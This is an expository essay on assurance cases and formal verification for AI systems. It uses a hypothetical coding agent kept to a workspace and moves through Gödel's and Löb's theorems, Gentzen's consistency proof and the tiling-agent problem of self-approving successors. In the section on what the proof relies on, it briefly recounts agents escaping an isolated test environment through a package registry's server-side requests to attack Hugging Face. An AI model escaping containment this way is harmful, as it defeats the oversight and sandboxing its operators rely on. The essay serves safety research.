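# Assurance arguments for AI systems that rest on stronger, unverified principles

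## Assurance cases and the premises they leave unproved

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a developer typically writes one before a major decision, such as whether to put a system into service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown safety by following design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to examine their system as a whole. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

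Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They report that the main complaint about safety cases is that they can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The practice is young in AI, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still describe the debate about it as nascent in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

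### Claims, argument steps, evidence and assumptions

An assurance case makes a top-level claim about a system and supports it with subclaims, which rest on further subclaims or on evidence. At each level, an argument step gives the reason why the supporting subclaims or evidence are enough. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of arguing that an aircraft element is safe because it is safe on the ground, in the air, and in the transition between the two. This step works only if the aircraft has no other modes, which is an assumption. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *assurance case*, defines a case as explicitly including such assumptions.

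Two graphical notations are widely used, Claims-argument-evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard, and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. Their diagrams are nearly the same but use different terms.

| Role in the case | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about the system, true or false | claim | goal (rectangle) |
| The reason why lower claims suffice for a higher one | argument | strategy (parallelogram) |
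| A pointer to a test report, proof file or other finding | evidence | solution (circle) |
| Something a step takes for granted | side claim, or side-warrant | assumption (oval marked A) |

CAE emphasizes a written justification for each step more than GSN does. GSN lets the author omit the strategy where the decomposition seems obvious. This worries Rushby because different readers may then supply different justifications.

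Every assurance case contains premises that it does not prove. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". It also forbids loops, so no goal may support itself, directly or through other goals. Because the diagram is finite and has no loops, every path down from the top claim ends at an assumption, an undeveloped goal, or an item of evidence. Even with evidence, someone has to judge that it supports the claim above it, and *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats that judgement as a separate step in the argument.

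A notation can display those premises but cannot show that they are true. The Working Group states plainly that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. Similarly, the 2011 edition of the ISO/IEC international standard on assurance cases required the contents and structure to exist but set no requirement on the quality of the contents.

Some premises do not appear in the diagram at all. Many argument steps are inductive: the subclaims strongly support the claim without guaranteeing it. Rushby's way of finding what is missing is to ask what would make the step deductive, so that true subclaims would guarantee the claim. Suppose an author has written

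p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *suggest* c.

Then there should be some further statement a, perhaps with small adjustments to the others, for which

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *imply* c.

If nobody can imagine such a premise a, Rushby regards the step as fallacious. In the aircraft example, a states that there are no other modes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author who cannot yet supply the missing premise should insert a placeholder side claim, such as "something missing here", with no evidence under it, so that the gap stays visible.

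### Three meanings of "sound"

Writers on assurance apply the word "sound" to systems, verifiers and arguments, with a different meaning for each. A system is sound when it behaves as claimed on every input and in every situation the claim covers. A verifier, which is a program or procedure that accepts or rejects candidates, is sound when it never accepts something false or unproved. It may still reject things that are true, so a proof checker that rejected every proof would be sound but useless. An argument is sound when it is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and its premises are true.

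Soundness in a proof checker, a system, or the published case for that system does not guarantee soundness in the other two. A sound proof checker can accept a correct proof about a badly built system if the proof concerns a model that omits the fault. A system may also be well built while the published case for it is worthless. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "interior doubt" for worries about steps that are logically valid but unsound in the context of use, which checking the logic cannot settle.

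A related distinction is between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification (the formal statement of the property it should have), and validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. A system can pass verification and still fail because its specification is wrong. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software.

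### A coding agent and its workspace

Suppose a company deploys an AI coding agent that edits files and runs commands on its own. The company claims that the agent never writes outside its workspace, the one directory where it is allowed to work. The company's assurance case supports this claim with two arguments.

The proof leg concerns a file-access guard that sits between the agent and the disk. For each write, the guard reads the requested path and either allows or refuses it. Engineers describe the guard in Lean, a proof assistant in which people write definitions and proofs, and they prove this theorem:

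for every path p, if p lies outside the workspace, then the guard refuses p.

Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, accepts it.

For the testing leg, the company runs the agent on 10,000 test tasks. A second AI model, the judge, checks the record of each run for writes outside the workspace and reports none.

The theorem is about a description of a guard, not about the agent or the guard running on the company's servers. To support the top claim, the company also needs the running guard to behave like the one in the Lean file, and every write to go through it, including writes by programs that the agent starts. "Outside the workspace" must also mean in Lean what it means to a customer. When the engineers wrote the definitions, they had to decide, for example, whether a path inside the workspace counts as outside if it links to a file elsewhere, and whether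 deleting a file counts as writing. The kernel cannot check whether they decided well.

### What the proof relies on

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give a general account of what such a proof leaves open. They write the safety of a program P as a statement about all its runs:

Safe(P): for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation.

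This is a Π₁ statement, logicians' term for one which says that every case passes some mechanical check. A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, stays true after each step of the program, and rules out a violation. But four conditions must hold for an accepted proof of Safe(P) to show that the deployed system is safe.

1. The verifier is sound. Otherwise the thing it accepted may not be a proof. In the example the verifier is Lean's kernel.
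2. The theory is consistent. A theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which people write proofs, here the logic of Lean, and it is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including false claims of safety.
3. The definitions say what is meant. Otherwise Safe(P) may be true without amounting to safety, as when the definition of "outside" overlooks links.
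4. The model matches the deployed system. Otherwise P may be safe while the machine that runs is not.

The proof establishes none of these, Kang and Kim write, and depends on all of them.

Consistency is a weak assumption, but it is enough here because any run that violated Safe(P) would be a finite computation. Any theory with basic arithmetic can prove, step by step, that such a run occurs. If the theory also proved Safe(P), it would be inconsistent. Kang and Kim also warn against confusing a fault in the theory with a fault in the verifier. A kernel can faithfully implement a theory that proves falsehoods, and even when the theory is good, the kernel can have a bug, as has happened with Lean.

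Mathematicians routinely accept the conditions on the verifier, the theory and the definitions without re-examining them for each theorem. The match between model and system is different because an adversary can test it on the deployed machine. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment. In Kang and Kim's interpretation, those tests treated the package registry as a way to fetch software packages, but the real registry would also issue server-side requests. A proof that the modelled environment was safe would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped. The file-access guard has the same weakness because it blocks only what passes through it.

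### What the tests rely on

10,000 runs without a violation cannot establish that violations never happen because, as Kang and Kim point out, no finite list of passed tests covers every input. The testing leg can support at most the weaker claim that violations are rare on tasks like those in the test set, and even this claim needs its own premises.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a test campaign requires a sound oracle (whatever judges the outcomes) and a sound test procedure, and that the tested software must be the actual software. They add a side claim that nothing else threatens the result, which also needs evidence. Rushby reproduces a fuller list from a case study of a shutdown system, which also covers whether the test cases are realistic and statistically representative and whether the test harness runs the tests correctly and reports what happened. Much of this corresponds to the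 conditions on the proof.

| The proof leg relies on | The testing leg relies on |
|---|---|
| a sound kernel | a sound judge, which never passes a run that contains an outside write |
| a consistent theory | a valid inference from the test tasks to the tasks the agent will meet |
| Lean definitions that say what is meant | grading instructions that say what is meant |
| a model that matches the guard in service | a tested agent, with tools and permissions, that matches the one in service |

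The parallel is not exact, because a contradiction in Lean's logic would undermine every proof in Lean, while a poor choice of test tasks undermines only one test campaign. The testing leg also needs a complete record of each run, since the judge cannot find a write that the harness failed to log.

The judge is a weaker instrument than the kernel in another respect. The tests that Kang and Kim discuss have definite answers: run the program for a fixed number of steps and see whether a violation occurs. An AI judge reading a record offers an opinion, which may be wrong about the very run in front of it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well a piece of evidence e discriminates between a claim c and its negation, and they mention a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

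[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose e is "the judge reports no violation in 10,000 runs". If the judge cannot detect outside writes and would have reported nothing either way, both probabilities are 1 and the measure is zero, regardless of the number of tasks.

The evidence must also be worded carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the claim should be N successive runs without failure and no other failures. For the coding agent, this means the company must not have discarded unfavorable runs to arrive at the 10,000 tasks.

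### When does an unproved premise weaken the conclusion?

Rejecting assurance cases for having unproved premises would mean rejecting all of them, because the rule against loops guarantees that every case has some. Kang and Kim defend proof on roughly these lines. Without a proof, the defender relies on a new claim about each system, supported only by test results. A proof makes the case depend largely on statements such as the consistency of the theory, which many proofs share and logicians have studied for a century. This is a fair defence of relying on the theory, but it gives much less support to the assumption that the model matches the system, which the company has to get right again for every deployment.

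Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, which they call indefeasibility, allows residual doubts if a case's authors have examined them and none is a credible threat to the conclusion. The coding agent example shows why they must check for doubts shared between the legs of a case as well as doubts within each leg. If the engineers never thought about links, both the Lean definition of "outside" and the judge's grading instructions will probably omit them, and the two legs will then fail together. Whether the company should trust its conclusion less therefore depends on which premises it has left unproved, the reasons to believe or doubt them, and whether their support is independent of the tools in question.

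## Why proving a theory consistent takes principles outside it

The proof about the coding agent's file-access guard provides assurance only if Lean's logic is consistent. An engineer cannot remove this premise by proving it in Lean. Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that no consistent theory of a very broad kind can prove its own consistency, and Lean's logic is of that kind. Proving such a theory consistent therefore requires assuming something that the theory does not supply.

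### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if a theory T is consistent and meets three conditions, T does not prove Con(T), a sentence in T's own language that expresses T's consistency.

1. A program can decide which statements are axioms of T.
2. T contains enough arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard proofs need roughly primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). This weak theory covers functions that a program can compute with loops whose length it fixes in advance, and it allows induction only for properties that such a program can check.
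3. T's formula for "provable in T" behaves like provability, in a sense that the rules P1 to P3 below make exact.

Statements about proofs fit into arithmetic because a proof is a string of symbols, and a program can code strings as numbers. Whether the number p codes a proof of the statement A is then a mechanical check. Write □A for the sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T", and ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not". The rules are these:

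- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

P1 holds because T can verify any given proof by calculation. P2 holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A together give a proof of B. P3 takes more work because it requires carrying out the argument for P1 inside T. The textbook chapter *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the length of this proof as about a dozen pages for ordinary arithmetic.

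The third condition excludes some misleading formulas. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability under which A counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code refutes it. In a consistent theory, the same statements satisfy Rosser's formula and the ordinary one. Yet T can prove the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's formula. T has a short refutation of 0 = 1, so the formula disregards any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code, and T can check the finitely many smaller codes one at a time. A reader who meets a theory that "proves its own consistency" should therefore check which definition of provability the proof uses. The guard's engineers face the same gap between a definition and its intended meaning with the word "outside".

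### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence that is equivalent, in T, to its own provability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does, by proving a more general result: if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. A consistent theory therefore proves "if A is provable, then A" only for those sentences A that it also proves, and not for every A.

The derivation also uses the diagonal lemma. For any property that T can express, the lemma gives a sentence S such that T proves that S is true if and only if S has that property. Here the property is "if this sentence is provable, then A", so T proves S ↔ (□S → A). Suppose T also proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following lines.

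1. S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 1 by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → A), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 3 by P2.
5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, by the supposition.
8. □S → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. S, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □S, from line 9 by P1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that he does. Löb's version replaces truth with provability, which makes the proof valid. Line 7 supplies the step from a sentence's being provable to the sentence itself.

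Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥, and T is inconsistent.

### A self-proof would be no evidence

Even if a consistent theory of this kind could prove its own consistency, contrary to what Gödel showed, the proof would give no reason to trust the theory. An inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, including the statement that it is consistent.

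Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of evidential support compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true and if it is false. Let the claim be "T is consistent" and the evidence be "T proves Con(T)". For a theory that meets Gödel's conditions, the evidence has probability 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The measure is then −1, its lowest possible value, and an engineer who found such a proof would have learned that the theory was inconsistent. Some weak theories that avoid Gödel's conditions do prove their own consistency. Their design guarantees the proof whether or not they are consistent, so the measure is zero. Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that a system's proof of its own consistency would hardly remove a doubt about that system.

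A weaker theory cannot supply the proof either. Early in the twentieth century, David Hilbert hoped to justify powerful theories such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, by proving them consistent with elementary reasoning about finite strings. But ZFC proves everything that any weaker part of it proves, so since ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), no part of it does.

A consistency proof for a theory T need not come from a stronger theory, which would be more doubtful than T. Chow points out that Gödel's theorem rules out theories whose theorems all belong to T, but leaves room for a theory that proves some things T does not and fails to prove others that T does. Gerhard Gentzen found such a theory in the 1930s. Kang and Kim, by contrast, describe the situation as an endless regress of stronger theories.

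### Gentzen's proof that arithmetic is consistent

Gentzen studied Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. PA allows induction for every property its language can express, however many times the property's definition alternates between "for all" and "there exists".

PA is easy to prove consistent. The whole numbers satisfy all its axioms, and they cannot both have and lack a property, so no contradiction follows from the axioms. Chow notes that mathematicians can carry out this proof in ZFC, or from much weaker axioms. But the proof assumes that an infinite collection exists and that statements of any complexity about it are meaningful. Someone who worries about PA may well be worried about these assumptions.

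Gentzen instead used ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. He needed the ordinals below ε₀ (epsilon-zero), which Chow writes as finite nested lists. A list is either empty or a finite sequence of lists. The larger of two lists is the one with the larger entry at the first position where they differ. If one list runs out before they differ, it is smaller. A list counts as an ordinal if its entries are ordinals that never increase from left to right.

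| List | Usual name |
|---|---|
| | 0 |
| (( )) | 1 |
| (( ),) | 2 |
| ((( ))) | ω, the first ordinal after all finite numbers |
| ((( )),) | ω + 1 |
| ((( )), (( ))) | ω · 2 |
| ((( ),)) | ω² |

The table contains only finite objects. According to *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024), Gentzen's proof needs only notations for ordinals. The symbol ε₀ stands for the first ordinal too large for this kind of notation.

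Every strictly decreasing sequence of these lists ends. A sequence starting at ω first drops to some finite number n, after which at most n steps remain. A sequence starting at ω² first drops to something of the form ω · k + n. It can lower n only finitely many times before it has to lower k. The new n can then be arbitrarily large, but k can also be lowered only finitely many times. Chow's general proof repeats this reasoning by induction on the depth of nesting. In a decreasing sequence, the first entries never increase, and they are less deeply nested than the lists that contain them, so they eventually stop changing. Then the number of copies of the first entry settles, then the next entry, and so on. The settled values form a decreasing sequence of shallower lists, which has to end.

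Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, complains that people often describe Gentzen's achievement very coarsely, as showing that induction up to ε₀ proves PA consistent. In his account, the proof goes like this:

1. Gentzen defines a function, ord, that assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA.
2. He defines a procedure, R, that turns any PA proof D of a contradiction into another PA proof of a contradiction, R(D), with ord(R(D)) < ord(D). Roughly, R unwinds an appeal to induction into its separate steps, or replaces a detour through a complicated statement by detours through simpler ones.
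3. Suppose some D is a PA proof of a contradiction. Then D, R(D), R(R(D)) and so on are all proofs of a contradiction, and their ordinals decrease forever.
4. No sequence of ordinals below ε₀ decreases forever. So there is no such D.

PRA can carry out the first three steps, because ord and R are functions of the simple kind that PRA covers. Everything beyond PRA is in step 4, and even there Gentzen needs only a restricted version: no *primitive recursive* sequence, meaning one that a program with loops of pre-set length can generate, descends forever below ε₀. Rathjen writes this as PRWO(ε₀), and the exact result is that PRA proves

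PRWO(ε₀) → Con(PA).

*Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states the assumption as an induction principle. If a property holds for an ordinal whenever it holds for all smaller ones, then it holds for every ordinal below ε₀. The principle covers only primitive recursive properties.

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove induction up to ε₀, since it would then prove Con(PA). It does prove induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, but it cannot prove the single statement that covers all of them.

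Gentzen's theory is PRA plus one kind of induction. It proves Con(PA), which PA does not, but it lacks PA's induction for properties with many alternating quantifiers, so it does not prove everything PA proves. *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) repeats a French mathematician's joke that Gentzen justified induction up to ω by induction up to ε₀. The same lectures give the logician Georg Kreisel's reply that PA applies induction up to ω to arbitrary statements, while Gentzen applies induction up to ε₀ only to statements without quantifiers. Whether this should make anyone more confident in PA is a philosophical question, but it does mean that a doubter has to examine a longer induction on simpler statements.

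Logicians have found other outside principles for the same purpose. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1941 lectures at Yale, Gödel proved consistency relative to a theory of computable functionals, which are operations that can take other operations as inputs.

### Reflection principles and progressions of theories

A person who uses T usually believes more than Con(T). They believe that what T proves is true. A reflection principle expresses this belief, as far as T's language allows. The local version consists of all sentences of the form

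□A → A.

Con(T) is the instance of local reflection, "if T proves A, then A", in which A is ⊥. A stronger, uniform version covers formulas with a variable and says that for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n). By Löb's theorem, T proves a local instance only when it already proves A. A consistent T therefore leaves some instances unproved, and adding them yields a new theory.

Adding Con(T) alone is enough to start a sequence of theories, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows with ZFC. Someone who accepts ZFC as sound should also accept ZFC⁺, which is ZFC plus the axiom Con(ZFC). Gödel's theorem applies again, so ZFC⁺ does not prove its own consistency, and adding that gives ZFC⁺⁺. After infinitely many steps, one can combine all the theories so far into a single theory, which has a decidable set of axioms but still cannot prove itself consistent. The sequence continues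 through larger and larger ordinals and stops only where no program can describe the axioms collected so far.

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing studied such progressions and found that for every true statement of the form "every case passes this mechanical check", which is the form of a safety claim, some progression proves the statement at stage ω + 1. To specify an infinite stage, a theory needs a program that lists the earlier stages, and many different programs will do. Turing chose the program to suit the statement, and a person can recognize that it lists proper stages only if they already know the statement is true, so this method can't settle an open safety question.

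Solomon Feferman's *Transfinite Recursive Progressions of Axiomatic Theories* (1962) added uniform reflection at each stage instead of consistency. He showed that some progression of this kind proves every true statement of arithmetic. Here too, choosing the right path requires knowledge that the theories do not provide.

Each theory in a progression is proved consistent by the next, but no theory in the progression proves that all of them are consistent. Adding Con(T) as an axiom to an assurance case therefore makes explicit the assumption that T is consistent, but gives no reason to believe it. Gentzen's proof is more useful to the reader because it derives Con(PA), the consistency of Peano arithmetic, from a statement about decreasing lists that the reader can consider separately.

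### What a safety theorem needs from its theory

The coding agent's case needs only the consistency of T, not the full reflection principle, because its theorem is that something never happens. If a violation did occur, T could reproduce that finite run and would then prove both that a violation occurs and that none does. This argument works even if some of T's other theorems are false.

A theory's consistency does not guarantee that its theorems about what will eventually happen are true. Take PA and add the false axiom ¬Con(PA). The new theory is consistent if PA is, because PA does not prove Con(PA). But it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually find one, when in fact the program runs forever. In the same way, a merely consistent theory could prove that the file-access guard eventually sends an alert after every refused write, even though some alerts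 are never sent. To rely on that theorem, the company would need the stronger premise that the theory is 1-consistent, meaning that it proves no false statement of the form "some case passes this mechanical check".

Gentzen's assumption covers both kinds of claim for PA. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* reports that PA proves his induction principle equivalent to PA's 1-consistency.

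### When incompleteness gets in the way

Engineers can still prove a particular guard safe. Suppose the file system has no links, and the guard reads a path one folder name at a time, using a counter to track the depth below the top of the workspace. An ordinary name adds one to the counter, and the symbol for "go up one folder" subtracts one. If the counter falls below zero, the guard refuses the path. Unless the guard has refused, the path so far leads to a place inside the workspace at the depth shown by the counter. This invariant holds at the start, and each further name preserves it. By induction on the number of names, the guard refuses every path that ends outside the workspace.

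A program can check each instance of this invariant, so PRA's limited induction is enough for the proof. The engineers may have used Lean, but the theorem does not depend on Lean's stronger axioms. If somebody found a contradiction in those axioms, the company could redo the argument in PRA.

Gödel's theorems do not apply to some useful theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the elementary theory of the real numbers with both. For each theory, a program can settle every statement in the language. If engineers can write a vehicle's braking condition as a statement of real arithmetic, a program can in principle determine whether it holds, although the calculation may take far too long.

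For real machines, too, the usual obstacle is the amount of computation required. As Kang and Kim observe, a computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking all its reachable states would prove it safe. No one can check that many states for a machine with billions of bits, so verifiers look for invariants instead.

Incompleteness prevents T from proving a safety claim that implies T is consistent. A simple example is a script that goes through all possible Lean proofs and writes outside the workspace only if it finds a proof of a contradiction. The script is safe if Lean's logic is consistent. But Lean cannot prove the script safe, because that claim is equivalent to Con(Lean).

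In a more realistic case, a guard lets the agent write to a path whenever the agent supplies a valid Lean proof that the path is inside the workspace. To certify this guard in Lean, the engineers would have to prove in Lean that, for every path p, if Lean proves "p is inside", then p is inside. Let q be a path that Lean can prove is outside. The engineers could then prove in Lean that Lean has no proof of "q is inside". Lean would have such a proof if it were inconsistent, so they would have proved Lean's consistency in Lean itself. By Gödel's theorem, Lean would then be inconsistent.

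The engineers can avoid this by having the guard accept only proofs in PA. Lean's logic has principles that PA lacks, and with them it can prove that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, and so that what PA proves about paths is correct. An AI agent that wants to trust a successor with the same reasoning powers cannot use this solution, at least not in so simple a form.

A theory may be unable to prove that a program halts even if the program has nothing to do with logic. Goodstein sequences start from a whole number written in base 2, with its exponents, and their exponents, also in base 2. To get the next number, one replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. One then writes the result in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with 4, subtracts 1, and continues. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the next number is already 26. Every such sequence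 eventually reaches 0, because one can attach a decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀ to its members. Rathjen recounts that Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. A short program that takes a starting number and computes its sequence until it reaches 0 therefore always halts, but PA cannot prove that it does. Such programs are unusual, and there is no reason to expect a file-access guard to resemble one.

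### Complexity as a supposed limit on verification

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues for a much broader obstacle, that no fixed sound verifier can certify all policy-compliant AI interactions once their complexity passes a certain threshold. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, which is low for a long regular string and high for a long random one. Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy, and writes P(x) for "the output satisfies the policy on this input".

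His main theorem is correct. For a sound theory T whose proofs a program can list, and for all large enough n, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof supposes that, for arbitrarily large n, T proves of some string x that no program shorter than n prints it. A program can then search T's proofs until it finds such a proof for a given n, and print x. The program needs to contain only a description of T and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly the logarithm of n, which is less than n when n is large. So a program shorter than n prints x, which is a contradiction because T proves only truths and has proved that no such program exists.

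This argument does not depend on the policy P. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for every consistent theory with basic arithmetic, there is a limit L such that the theory cannot prove of any specific string that its complexity exceeds L. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that L is well under 10,000 for Python programs. If T cannot prove K(x) > n, it also cannot prove the conjunction of that statement with another.

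Hasan's corollary drops the second half of the conjunction and concludes that T cannot certify all compliant interactions of high complexity, that is, prove P(x) for all of them. This does not follow, because certifying that an output obeys a policy does not require proving anything about the output's complexity. Suppose the policy is that the first bit of x is 0. Half of all strings of any length comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex. A verifier can certify each of them by reading one bit. In the more natural example of the coding agent, a file name of a million random characters has very high complexity, but the guard can still check that the file is in the workspace.

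The same holds for every policy that a program can check on a given interaction. If x complies, the check is a finite calculation that any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce as a proof of P(x), so the corollary is false for these policies.

Its conclusion is true for some policies. Suppose the output is itself a program, and the policy is that this program never causes a violation on any input. No procedure can list exactly the programs that comply, so any sound theory cannot prove that infinitely many of them comply. Only finitely many strings have complexity below a given bound, so some of these unprovable cases lie above it. But this follows from Turing's undecidability theorem. These programs are hard to certify because the policy covers every possible run.

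Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, arguing that this avoids the need for a universal verifier. Attaching proofs can be good engineering, since checking a proof often takes less computation than finding one. But the limit he describes still applies, because his theorem already concerns proofs about individual interactions. If P(x) is not provable in T, the system has no proof in T to attach.

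## Reasoning systems that vouch for themselves or their successors

Engineers who work in Lean can certify a guard that accepts proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), because Lean's logic is stronger than PA. An agent has no such advantage when it judges a successor whose reasoning is as strong as its own. Suppose the coding agent can write and start new versions of itself, and the company wants the claim about the workspace to hold after each replacement. It therefore allows the agent to take an action, including starting a successor, only if the agent has a proof that no write outside the workspace will result. The successor follows the same rule.

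In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called such systems tiling agents because each agent approves a near copy of itself and the copies form a repeating pattern. The problem also arises for an agent that never builds a successor. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so keeping its own goals stable is much the same task as building a successor that shares them.

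An agent that builds a more capable successor cannot predict the successor's actions and check them one by one. Instead, it has to argue that those actions will be safe based on how the successor chooses them. Researchers call this reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

### The Löbian obstacle

Call an action good if neither the action nor any agent it starts ever writes outside the workspace. Agent 1 and agent 2 both write their proofs in a theory T, and □A means that T proves A. Agent 1 wants to prove in T that starting agent 2 is good, and it might argue like this:

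1. Agent 2 takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b is good.
2. So if agent 2 takes b, then □(b is good).
3. □(b is good) → b is good.
4. So if agent 2 takes b, then b is good.

Agent 1 can tell from agent 2's code that agent 2 takes an action only if the formal theory T proves that the action is good. But agent 1 does not know which action agent 2 will take, so it must show in T, for every action agent 2 might consider, that if T proves the action good, then the action is good. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that it already proves good. For the same reason, engineers cannot certify in Lean a guard that accepts any Lean proof.

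A cleverer argument will not help if agent 2 carries out every requested action that T proves good, because line 4 is then equivalent to line 3 for any requested action. Agent 1 therefore refuses to start agent 2, even though agent 2 follows the same rule and is just as safe.

### Three generations with weaker and weaker theories

Agent 1 can approve agent 2 if agent 1 has the stronger theory. Goodness is a claim that something never happens, so agent 1 needs to know only that agent 2's theory is consistent. Let three agents use these theories:

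- T₃ is PA.
- T₂ is PA plus the axiom Con(T₃).
- T₁ is PA plus the axiom Con(T₂).

Agent 2 acts only on proofs in T₂, and agent 1's theory, T₁, has an axiom that T₂ is consistent. Agent 1 can therefore prove that whatever agent 2 does is good, so it starts agent 2. By the same argument, agent 2 starts agent 3, which reasons only in PA. Agent 3 can approve an agent with a still weaker theory, or a fixed program whose safety it can prove directly, but not a copy of itself.

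The agents also differ in which scripts they can run, such as one that writes outside the workspace only if it finds a contradiction in a given theory. All three theories are consistent, so every script in the table is harmless.

| Agent | Theory | Successor it can approve | Searches it can approve | Search it must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₁ | agent 2 | T₂ and T₃ | T₁ |
| 2 | T₂ | agent 3 | T₃ | T₂ |
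| 3 | T₃ | no copy of itself | none of the three | T₃ |

Ordinary file edits do not depend on theorems like these, so the agents remain almost as good at everyday tasks. The more serious problem is that the line of successors ends. A company that wants a thousand generations must give the first agent about a thousand nested consistency assumptions, and each new version is logically weaker than the one it replaces.

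Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For self-modification, this could mean limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. If the second agent supplies a proof for each action it proposes, the first can check that proof in its own theory and needs no general principle about the second agent's reasoning. But the first agent then has to stay in service and check every proof.

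### Keeping the same theory

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory. The theory T contains a symbol κ for a whole number that T does not specify. For every formula φ, it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Each agent now acts only on a proof that nothing will be written outside the workspace in the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, starting agent 2 takes one step, in which nobody writes outside the workspace. Agent 2 then acts only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and by the axiom its action really is safe for κ − 1 steps, which together with the first step gives κ safe steps. Agent 1 can therefore approve agent 2, and agent 2 can approve a copy of itself in the same way.

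This avoids Löb's theorem because the axiom yields slightly less than T proved. Taking φ to be a contradiction shows that T proves "if κ > 0, then T is consistent", so by Gödel's theorem T cannot prove that κ > 0. People outside the system can see by induction that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, and conclude that the agents are safe forever. But T cannot carry out that induction about itself, so the permanent guarantee needs a stronger theory. The method also requires a goal that can be stated as safety over a limited number of steps.

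*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related method, model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4. Its example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates cannot change the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, engineers need to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its logic proves only truths. If they can, each version needs a reason to trust the proofs that later versions will accept.

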